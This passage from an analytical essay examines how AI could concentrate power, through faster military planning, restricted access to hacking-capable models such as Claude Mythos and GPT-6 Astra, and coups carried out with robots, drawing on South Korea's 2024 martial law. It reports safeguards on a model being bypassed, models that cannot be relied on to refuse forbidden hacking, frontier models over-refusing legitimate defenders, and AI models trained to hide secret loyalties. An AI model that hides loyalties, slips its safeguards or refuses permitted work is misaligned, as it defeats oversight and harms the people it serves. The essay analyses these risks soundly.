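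A stronger version of the argument is that good planning multiplies the value of every other capability. Suppose it gets 20% more out of whatever an actor has. A government with resources of 1,000 gains 200, and an opposition movement with resources of 10 gains 2. If both have the adviser, the government is still exactly 100 times as strong. So a pure multiplier changes the balance only if one side has it and the other doesn't. (A weak side with a brilliant plan sometimes does better than this, for example by finding the one thing its opponent can't afford to lose.)

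Chance limits what a plan can achieve. If a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, it works about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If a better adviser raises each step to 95%, it works about 60% of the time. This partly supports the multiplier argument, because small improvements at each step compound into a large one. But the plan still fails about 40% of the time, and no adviser can improve the odds of a step that depends on the weather or a general's health.

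Missing information is harder to overcome. An adviser that used only the targeting database would have identified the school in Minab as a barracks, however capable it was. A better one might have searched the internet first. Opponents also hide things, and the director of a Ukrainian drone company told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

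Institutions are slow as well. A plan that takes a minute to write may need missiles that take years to build, or a treaty that a parliament has to ratify. The Pentagon was slow to change even its own software. In February it set a six-month deadline for removing Claude, and staff were still using it in late September, weeks after the deadline.

The war in Iran is the closest thing to a real test, though only of faster targeting. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was "mostly exhausted". O'Connor writes that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively under blockade. The bombing had weakened Iran's position if there was no deal, but the blockade had also weakened America's, and neither side had accepted the other's terms. Steven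 Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Maven generated targets, but people had to decide whether hitting them would win the war.

A virtual Bismarck might have advised against the war, but the advice would have mattered only if leaders had listened. Bismarck himself was forced out in 1890 because the new emperor, Wilhelm II, wanted to make his own policy.

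Opponents will also have AI advisers. Amodei accepts that comparably powerful AI could counter these strategies, but worries that the leading country will pull further ahead by using its AI to build the next generation. Without such a lead, two equally capable AI advisers might largely cancel each other out. Payne's games suggest they might also escalate a conflict into war.

### Who no longer has to know

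Even if AI plans no better than a good general staff, it can plan with far fewer people. Everyone who helps prepare a campaign learns something about it, and might object, warn a journalist or point out a mistake. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. Among 2,000 people, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Among 20 people it is about 2%. Real people influence each other, so the true figures would differ.

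Amodei's main fear about military AI is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Maven is far from that, because thousands of pilots, sailors and mechanics still have to carry out the strikes, and they can refuse. But a sailor who launches a cruise missile gets coordinates, and can't tell from them that the building is a school. The analysts who handle the images are much more likely to notice, but Maven reduces the work they do. AI companies may not know whether their models contributed to a strike either. In June Amodei said he didn't know whether Claude had played a part in the Minab strike, according to Clubic.

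A target list can be wrong even when a large staff works on it. Albergotti's sources say that thousands of people gathered the intelligence behind such lists, yet the school stayed on the list. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 might have prevented the strike if the note had reached the right database, and software is good at making that kind of connection. Maven also shows the same map to more people than any earlier system did. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers from Palantir's claims about growth that it now has about 80,000.

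Probasco notes that Maven can restrict the data each user sees according to their role and clearance. This is sensible when allies share the system, but it also means that whoever sets the permissions decides who finds out about an operation in time to object.

AI may change political planning more than military planning. A leader who wants to do something illegal usually has to confide in lawyers, officers and officials early on, because he needs their expertise to judge whether it is feasible. With a good AI adviser, he could make much of that assessment alone. He would still need other people to carry out the plan, but they would hear about it later and have less time to organise against it.

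## Breaking into computers: who was given Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

Spying and sabotage by computer take fewer people than most secret operations, but until recently those people had to be rare specialists. These specialists look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider do things the software's owner never intended, and write programs called exploits to take advantage of them. The most valuable vulnerabilities are "zero-days", which the software's developers don't know about and so haven't fixed.

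Someone who breaks into an opponent's computers can read files that reveal the worst deal the opponent would accept, or can make refusing a deal worse for the opponent by threatening to shut down a bank or a power station. In spring 2026, Anthropic had to decide who could use Claude Mythos, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws.

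### Chosen by Anthropic

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it didn't plan to release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave it to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers got a similar model. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use.

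Anthropic said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many unfixed flaws, the company published only a cryptographic fingerprint, so that it could later prove what it had known without helping anyone exploit the flaws.

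In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they were chosen because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The criterion is a sensible way to protect many people quickly, but a regional hospital would be unlikely to meet it and would have to depend on its suppliers meeting it.

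### 32 steps

A company that calls its own model dangerous is also advertising it, so outside tests are more useful than the company's claims. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quoting AISI's figures).

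The simulated network was an easy target because nobody was watching for intruders, some common security tools were missing, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, and said it couldn't be sure the model could attack well-defended ones.

The model wasn't obviously cheaper than a human attacker either. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Once participants' free use ran out, Anthropic charged them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so an attempt that used the whole budget would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. With three successes in ten, that is roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per completed attack. An expert who charged $200 an hour would cost $4,000 for 20 hours' work. But experts are scarce and can refuse the job or talk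 about it afterwards, whereas anyone with unrestricted access to the model could start another hundred copies. Mythos 5.2, released in November, costs about a third as much per token, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### The company, "or rather the United States"

Large American banks got early access to Claude Mythos. On 26 April, Cyprus Mail (2026) carried a Reuters report that Anthropic planned to include European banks soon. Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's Bundesbank, complained that banks without the model couldn't test which of their weaknesses it would find. *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (Canepa, 2026) reports that he wanted European governments to approach "the company — or rather the United States". Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* reports that EU officials also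 pressed for access, but that Anthropic, citing short notice, did not attend a European Parliament session on the model on 6 May.

Around the end of April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving Claude Mythos to roughly 70 more companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials were worried about security and thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

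The government had its own interest in who got access. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, was among the roughly 50 organisations with access, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, and the administration was seeking more. Its own policy was an obstacle, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around that designation and use Mythos.

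In June the US government showed that it could also cut off access to a model. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a successor to Claude Mythos. Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards that blocked dangerous hacking requests, and Mythos 5, for chosen partners, had fewer safeguards. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

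The order came after researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner, reported getting Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised the government early access to new models, staff to work alongside its testers and a significant amount of computing power. Some of this built on earlier cooperation, so it isn't clear how much the government gained from the suspension. The government put similar pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

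British banks were still waiting for access to Mythos on 14 July, eleven weeks after the report that European and British banks would get it soon. Seers reports in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that only a very small number of banks in Britain had the model, mainly the local operations of American lenders, and that the big British banks had no date for getting it. Harriet Rees, a bank executive who advises the British government on AI, wanted the country to build its own models and develop relationships with AI companies in countries such as France and China, so that it would have better alternatives if it couldn't get a model like Mythos.

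### Astra's unnamed testers

OpenAI faced a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model at that level. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That is a much stronger claim than AISI made about Mythos Preview, though it comes from OpenAI's own evaluation.

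OpenAI released Astra to ordinary customers within the month, but at first only a small group of "alpha testers" got its full hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), they included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, and OpenAI declined to name them. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether a foreign electricity company asked for access and was turned down. Fortune also reports that OpenAI considers defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue, so the organisations it selects may be ones it wants as customers.

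The next group was to get access through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. Restrictions slow these defenders down. When OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from frontier models. Astra can also still be tricked into forbidden hacking work. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, it refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch the rest.

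Anthropic's models have become easier to access since October, when the company opened applications for three levels of access. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules in force in December.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | organisations and individuals | no default limit | two days |
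| Red Team Access | authorised test attacks | organisations | up to 75 | two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | organisations | up to 25 | none |

All three levels ban extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Under its October criteria, Anthropic also considers whether someone could force the applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence services or police. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also judges the new application.

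### The price of waiting

Suppose a bank faces a 1% chance each month of a break-in that would cost it £500 million, and using the best model would halve that chance. Each month without the model costs the bank £2.5 million on average. Access today is therefore worth up to £15 million if the bank could get an equally good model elsewhere in six months, and up to £60 million if it would have to wait two years. Whoever controls access can demand up to that much, in money or other concessions, so their bargaining power depends heavily on how long the model's lead lasts.

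There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has demanded political concessions for access. But Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI companies could cut weaker states off from their models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. The American government could use its veto over access in the same way, for example during trade talks.

The holder can also decide whose systems get protection first. This matters less for shared software. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every customer who installs the update benefits, including those in countries without access. It matters more for a bank's own software, which the bank may have to scan itself.

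### Four to seven months

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating three months later. But if a second company also limits its model to approved users, the only people who gain access are those whom the first company turned down and the second accepts.

Open-weight models make a bigger difference because nobody can recall them after release. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the gap in general AI capabilities had averaged four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, published in October, puts the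 gap in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months.

Going by AISI's range, an open-weight model was due to match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and one is due to match Astra between January and April 2027. The lead on the most dangerous tasks is probably longer. The Decoder reports that when AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model on offensive cyber tasks, it was far behind the leading American models and couldn't do the hardest exploits. These gaps are also measured from a model's release, but some partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it, and Anthropic had it even earlier.

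### When six months is enough

A six-month lead may do little harm. Even without access, the bank in the example has a 94% chance of going six months without a break-in (0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94). A company that expects rivals to catch up soon also has a reason to treat its customers fairly.

Six months is still a long time for an attacker. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about two months. A skilled attacker with the same model might copy a ministry's files in an afternoon and leave a hidden way back in. The ministry couldn't recover its secrets by getting the model later. A plotter trying to disable or seize military systems might need the advantage for only one night.

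A short lead is also dangerous if it grows. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and starts using AI to speed up its research, so that it moves 1.5 times as fast as the follower. The gap then grows by half a month every month and reaches 12 months after a year. The leader could extend its lead more directly by hacking its rivals to sabotage them, but a follower could also hack the leader, steal its model and catch up immediately.

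AISI's figures show no sign so far that the gap is compounding. It narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, while the leading companies used more and more AI in their own research. That is only moderately reassuring, because AISI compared released models, and a company could be further ahead with models it hasn't released.

### Two hundred users or two hundred thousand

If more people can use a model, its developer and its government have less power over each of them, but more people can misuse it. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If 200,000 got them, and 1 in 10,000 turned out to be hostile or let a criminal take over its account, there would be 20 attackers. At the same rate, the expected number among the roughly 200 organisations admitted by June would be 0.02.

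Better protection for 200,000 organisations might justify twenty more attackers, if those organisations can repair their systems in time. By June, Anthropic was saying that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and repairing them. Publishing a flaw also puts everyone who is slow to update at risk. In one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This favours a staggered release that starts with the maintainers of widely used software, although those who have to wait must trust whoever chose the order.

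Anthropic and OpenAI now give more people access but keep the models on servers where they can monitor use. Anthropic stores customers' data for 30 days by default and can restrict or withdraw a user's access if it sees activity that breaks its rules. This should limit the damage that 20 hostile users can do, but it leaves the other 199,980 dependent on Anthropic and, indirectly, on the US government, which has already made it switch off two models. Neither Anthropic nor the US government can take away an open-weight model that a bank in Frankfurt runs on its own computers, but the same is true of a model run by extortionists. The Decoder notes that the safeguards on such models are easy to bypass.

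### Capability is not power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think arguments like these move too quickly from what AI can do to what its owner can achieve. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) defines power as the ability to change one's environment, and argues that a more capable AI doesn't automatically have more of it. People and institutions first have to adopt a technology, which usually takes decades, and in that time others can regulate it, compete with it or defend themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting AI to a few trusted parties, which they argue concentrates power and creates a single point of failure, because everyone who relied on the restriction is unprepared once the technology leaks. They would rather strengthen many defenders, who can also use AI to find flaws in their own software.

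The events of 2026 support part of this. The most impressive independent test used an undefended network. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the latest models' cyber performance continues long-term trends and is not a sudden jump, so defenders had some warning. Anthropic's control over Mythos was also easy to contest. The US government overruled the company within ten weeks of the first announcement, and OpenAI had a comparable model within five months.

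But slow adoption protects people less from hacking than from most other uses of AI. A hospital that wants AI to improve its care has to buy the system, test it and train its staff. An attacker doesn't need the hospital's consent, and the hospital's computers are already connected to the internet. The hospital is slower to defend itself, because it has to install updates without interrupting treatment. If institutions are as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, attackers will have more time before the defences are ready.

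Their distinction is more convincing when applied to what happens after a break-in. Someone who shuts down a country's payment system can demand a ransom or cause panic, but the country's tax officials and police won't obey him. A government that steals an opposition party's messages can send its own police to talk to members who are wavering or have broken a law.

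## Using force: South Korea's martial law of 2024 and autonomous weapons

A president who wants more power than the law allows already commands police and soldiers. On 3 December 2024 Yoon Suk Yeol, then president of South Korea, sent both against the country's parliament. The attempt collapsed within about six hours, partly because some of the people he relied on were slow to act or refused orders. The case is therefore useful for considering what would change if a president could use machines instead of people.

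### Six hours in Seoul

At 10:27 p.m. Yoon declared martial law on television. The opposition, which held a majority in the National Assembly, had moved to cut his budget and impeach his officials. He accused it of working with North Korean communists. A decree banned the activities of the assembly and political parties. South Korea had not been under martial law since its years of military rule.

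The Constitutional Court later described Yoon's orders in a judgment available in English as The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. He told his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to send troops to the assembly. Some arrived by helicopter, broke windows and entered the main building. Yoon phoned the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered a complete blockade. Some lawmakers got in by climbing over fences, but others never got in. Yoon then told the army's special forces to "break down the door and pull out those inside".

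The assembly can end martial law by a majority of its 300 members, so it needed 151 votes. At 1:02 a.m., the 190 lawmakers who had made it inside voted unanimously to end it, about 12 minutes after Yoon ordered them pulled out. The troops would have had to remove 40 of them to prevent a majority. The soldiers began to withdraw nine minutes after the vote, and the cabinet lifted martial law at 4:30 a.m.

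Yoon said he had only wanted to warn the public about the opposition. The Constitutional Court rejected this claim and removed him from office in April 2025. Judge Hong, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, notes that the ruling was unanimous and that the court also criticised the opposition for failing to compromise. In February 2026 a criminal court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* explains that sending armed troops to paralyse the assembly was enough for the crime, even without a massacre or a long battle. Yoon has appealed, and the next ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*.

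### Noodles in Suwon

Reluctance stopped some parts of the plan and made no difference to others.

| Step | How people responded | Did reluctance hinder it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flying drones to Pyongyang in October | the military flew them | no |
| Consulting the cabinet | most ministers objected | no |
| Sealing off the assembly | police closed it off | no, although some lawmakers climbed in |
| Removing lawmakers | soldiers broke in but didn't clear the chamber | yes, together with barricades and protesters |
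| Arresting politicians | a senior intelligence official says he refused to help, and the police chief says he ignored a request to track them | yes |
| Raiding the election commission's headquarters | soldiers took staff's phones and photographed the computer system | no |
| Raiding its training centre in Suwon | some soldiers stopped at rest areas on the way | yes, it delayed them |

According to an opposition lawmaker, some soldiers sent to the commission also passed the time eating noodles in a convenience store because they thought their orders were illegal. The police chief's claim is more suspect because he made it while under investigation. He got 12 years in prison for his part in the insurrection.

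The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. But some of the restraint came from Yoon. Financial News (2026) reports that the criminal court found he had tried to limit the use of force, and that soldiers carried almost no live ammunition. The defence ministry counted more than 9,000 live rounds, though most may have stayed in boxes or vehicles. AP's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) describes the power grab as poorly planned, so a better-prepared president might have got further with the same soldiers.

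People also can't refuse to join a plan they don't know about. Special forces soldiers on standby that afternoon heard only that the situation with North Korea was serious. Two defendants in the insurrection trial were acquitted because the evidence didn't show that they had understood and shared its purpose. Two months before martial law, the military had flown drones over Pyongyang. An appeals court found that the flights were meant to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, and sentenced Yoon to 23 years over them on 4 December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

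Human loyalty can also help a leader. After the assembly impeached Yoon, his security service stopped investigators from arresting him on 3 January 2025. The investigators arrested him twelve days later, on their second attempt. ICTJ's *South Korea’s Supreme Court Upholds Prison Sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that his use of these guards contributed to a seven-year sentence, which is now final.

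### Wanting to be on the winning side

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains military coups as a coordination problem among soldiers. As Davidson summarises the theory in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, soldiers don't want a bloodbath with their own side, so in a struggle for power most of them want to back the winner. Each one therefore has to guess what the others will do.

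A simple version of the choice needs three numbers. Let p be a soldier's estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds, F the cost to him of joining a coup that fails, and S the cost of opposing one that succeeds. He joins if

p × S > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + S)

If joining a failed coup is as bad for an officer as not joining a successful one, he joins once he thinks the coup has a better than even chance. If joining a failed coup is twice as bad, he needs to be 67% sure. His own opinion of the government doesn't affect this calculation. An unpopular government can survive because every officer expects the others to defend it, and a plotter with a tenth of the army can win if he convinces the rest that everyone else has already joined him.

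This explains why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have won. Davidson also mentions the tactic of calling the top commanders together, telling them they have all agreed to the coup, and seeing whether anyone objects. Kim did something similar three minutes after Yoon's declaration, when he gave orders to senior commanders by video conference and threatened to punish disobedience. The assembly's vote to reject martial law had the opposite effect. Because it was public, each soldier knew that the others had also learned of it.

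Guessing wrong could lead to a long prison sentence. Besides the police chief's 12 years, the former prime minister got 15, according to ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026). For a soldier who can't tell who will win, going slowly is a sensible way to avoid choosing a side. The soldiers who dawdled may have acted from conscience, caution or both, and we can't tell from the theory how much each contributed.

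Hesitation doesn't always protect a democracy, though. In a typical military coup, the plotters occupy the important buildings first and then need everyone else to do nothing. The soldiers' hesitation hurt Yoon because he needed them to remove a large number of lawmakers within two and a half hours.

### Loyal openly, loyal secretly, or out of reach

Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could let plotters seize power without soldiers' support. The first of the three risk factors they identify is singular loyalty, which in an army would mean robots and drones that put one leader's orders above the law. They expect armies to be cautious about fully autonomous systems, but think competition with other countries could rush them. In the interview, Davidson adds that current US law might allow the military to program robots simply to follow the president's instructions.

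The second is secret loyalty. A robot could appear to serve the law, pass its security tests, and still act for a hidden master during a crisis. This would be harder to oppose than open loyalty because parliament and the generals would have no reason to object when the army bought the robots. The idea has some experimental support, since researchers have built language models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But such a model is still far from an army of disloyal robots.

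The third factor is exclusive access. A few people with much better AI than everyone else could hack the robots an army already has, or design weapons without engineers who might alert a journalist. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. The factors can also reinforce each other. For example, a president with better strategic advice than his opponents could use it to work out how to introduce loyal robots without causing alarm.

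Singular and secret loyalties become dangerous only once governments and armies put advanced AI in important positions. Davidson thinks military coups are very unlikely in mature democracies today and worries more about elected leaders who gradually remove the checks on their own power, as in Venezuela. Such leaders still need many supporters who find their reasons at least somewhat plausible. A leader whose AI staff followed instructions would not need to give them plausible reasons.

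### The same night with robots

Suppose Yoon had sent robots to the assembly instead of soldiers. For them to have changed the outcome, all of the following would have to be true:

1. The army has enough robots near the assembly, charged and ready, to get there before the vote.
2. They can get past barricades, pick out lawmakers in a crowd of staff, reporters and protesters, and carry away people who struggle.
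3. They take orders directly from Yoon or Kim and don't check whether an order is legal.
4. No general, court, manufacturer or hacker can switch them off.
5. Human soldiers and police either help or stay out of the way.
6. Yoon gives a clear order early enough and accepts the injuries it may cause.

The last assumption is uncertain because the criminal court found that Yoon tried to limit force. Robots that followed such a limit exactly might also have stopped at a barricade.

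If all six hold, the robots would probably have prevented the vote. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed with 10% of the forces secretly loyal to its leader, if the other 90% do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Yoon deployed about 1,580 troops. If a tenth had been robots loyal to him, he would have had 158 robots, or about four for each of the 40 lawmakers he needed to remove.

The soldiers left the assembly after lawmakers voted to lift martial law, but robots that answered only to Yoon would have stayed until he told them to leave, so the vote would have mattered less. He could also have used them to guard his residence in January 2025, when his human guards eventually let investigators through.

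The seventh assumption, needed to keep power the next morning, is that officials, bank staff and power-station workers will cooperate with the new regime or that AI can do their work. OpenAI's directors couldn't run a company without its staff, and a country is much harder to run. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave up power because too many people refused to cooperate. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace those people, but this would take far more than a few hundred robots.

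### What drones do in Ukraine

In 2025 most attack drones in the war in Ukraine still had a human pilot, who steered by video from a distance. Jamming often cuts the radio link just before a drone arrives, so some drones carry software that keeps them on course to the pilot's chosen target for the last part of the flight. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), estimated that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These drones still need pilots, but the software makes each pilot much more effective.

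Ground robots have also begun to replace soldiers in the most dangerous places. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with only robots and drones. People still armed and repaired the machines and drove them by remote control. If Yoon had sent such robots to the assembly, their operators could have hesitated as his soldiers did, although it might be easier to follow a bad order from a screen several kilometres away.

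The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Some weapons have fired without a human decision on each attack for decades, mainly to defend ships against incoming missiles, which are easy to tell apart from people. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 but reportedly delivered only hundreds.

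In June 2026 Amodei wrote that a fully automated drone army "sounds like science fiction today", though he worries that one could soon obey unlawful orders. Policing a city is harder than most battlefield tasks. A drone at the front can treat any tank in a given area as hostile, while a robot in Seoul would have to deal with thousands of unarmed people, most of whom Yoon wouldn't have wanted to kill.

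A ruler who is prepared to kill could manage with much simpler machines. Small armed drones above the assembly might have kept most lawmakers from entering, without having to carry anyone out. The second assumption is therefore a strong safeguard if the president wants a bloodless coup, but a weak one otherwise.

### Mechanics, rival forces and massacres

Robots need maintenance, electricity and spare parts, and the people who provide these could go on strike. In the long run this is a serious obstacle, as it is for any regime that depends on workers. But Yoon's martial law lasted about six hours, and robots serviced that morning might not have needed a mechanic until it was over. The mechanics would then have had to decide whether to oppose a government that already controlled the streets, and under Singh's theory many would have waited to see what others did.

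A country can also divide its weapons among several forces. South Korea had special forces, a capital defence command, military counterintelligence and the police, but this was a weak check because all of them were ultimately under the president. Dividing forces works as a check only if no single person can order or dismiss their commanders. But Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that although rival forces make coups more likely to fail, creating a new one can provoke the existing army into attempting a coup.

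A serious objection is that human soldiers also obey terrible orders. In May 1980, South Korean paratroopers killed well over a hundred civilians in Gwangju. A robot wouldn't panic or take revenge, and it could record everything it did for a later trial. If engineers could reliably build robots that wouldn't fire on unarmed crowds, those robots might be safer than paratroopers.

The difficulty is that robots with the same software will tend to make the same choice. Suppose ten human units each have a 70% chance of obeying an illegal order, and they decide independently. The chance that all ten obey is

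0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%

If ten robot units share software that has a 70% chance of obeying an order, there is a 70% chance that all ten obey and a 30% chance that none do. Human units aren't fully independent, since each watches what the others do, so the real difference between human and robot units is smaller than it would be if they were. But an army of identical robots could all refuse an order to overthrow a democracy or all carry it out, and people might not know which until someone gave the order.

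### An off switch for the courts

Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons and the systems that coordinate them should answer to court orders, legislation and senior human officers instead of blindly following commands. A legal panel or the courts could control an "off switch", or developers could train the systems to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight.

A court-controlled off switch for autonomous weapons might have been too slow in South Korea. The assembly voted to lift martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it, while the Constitutional Court took almost four months to rule on his impeachment. Judges would have to be on call at night and have a connection to the weapons that the president couldn't block. They would also need protection, since Yoon's targets included a former chief justice. An enemy who stole the switch could disarm the country during a war.

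Building a few simple prohibitions into a robot would be easier than having it judge whether martial law is legal. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law in a real emergency, and at 10:30 p.m. a robot might have been unable to tell whether there was one. But even under martial law, the president can't suspend the assembly. A robot with a rule never to keep lawmakers out of the assembly building could have followed it without knowing whether North Korea posed a threat. Such a rule still fails if someone has secretly changed the software, which is why Davidson and colleagues also want independent groups to test the systems and search for hidden loyalties.

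They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. If each supplier's robots have the same 70% chance of obeying, two suppliers with independent software reduce the chance that all the robots obey to 49% (0.7 × 0.7), and five reduce it to 17%. But part of the army may be enough for a coup, and the chance that at least one supplier's robots obey rises from 70% with one supplier to 91% with two (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). Having several suppliers therefore helps against a partial coup only if the other robots, or human forces, are willing and able to stop the disloyal ones. Robots that do nothing in a crisis would have been harmless when Yoon sent troops to the National Assembly, but they also wouldn't stop a coup by someone else.

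Amodei also wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police, while allowing them against foreign enemies. Because this rule is simple, a general who saw armed robots in the capital would know at once that someone was breaking the law, and that other generals could see it too. In Singh's terms, the ban would make it easier for generals to coordinate against the president.

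A president who ignores the constitution may ignore the ban too, so the ban would work better if the army kept the weapons far from the capital or limited where they could operate. The ban also wouldn't cover foreign operations with a domestic purpose. Yoon's drones flew over Pyongyang, but according to the court, they were meant to help him take control in Seoul.

Davidson and colleagues also want AI companies' terms of service for government contracts to prohibit help with coups, because a president can't change those terms by himself. This safeguard conflicts with their advice to use several suppliers, because a government with several can more easily give the work to another if one refuses.

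## Setting limits on military use: Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already ruled out some uses of its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, but didn't address coups. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to drop these limits, and the government tried to cut the company off from much of its business. Most of the facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin draws on the two sides' emails.

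### Two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't technically enforce these limits or see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so it had to trust the Pentagon to follow them.

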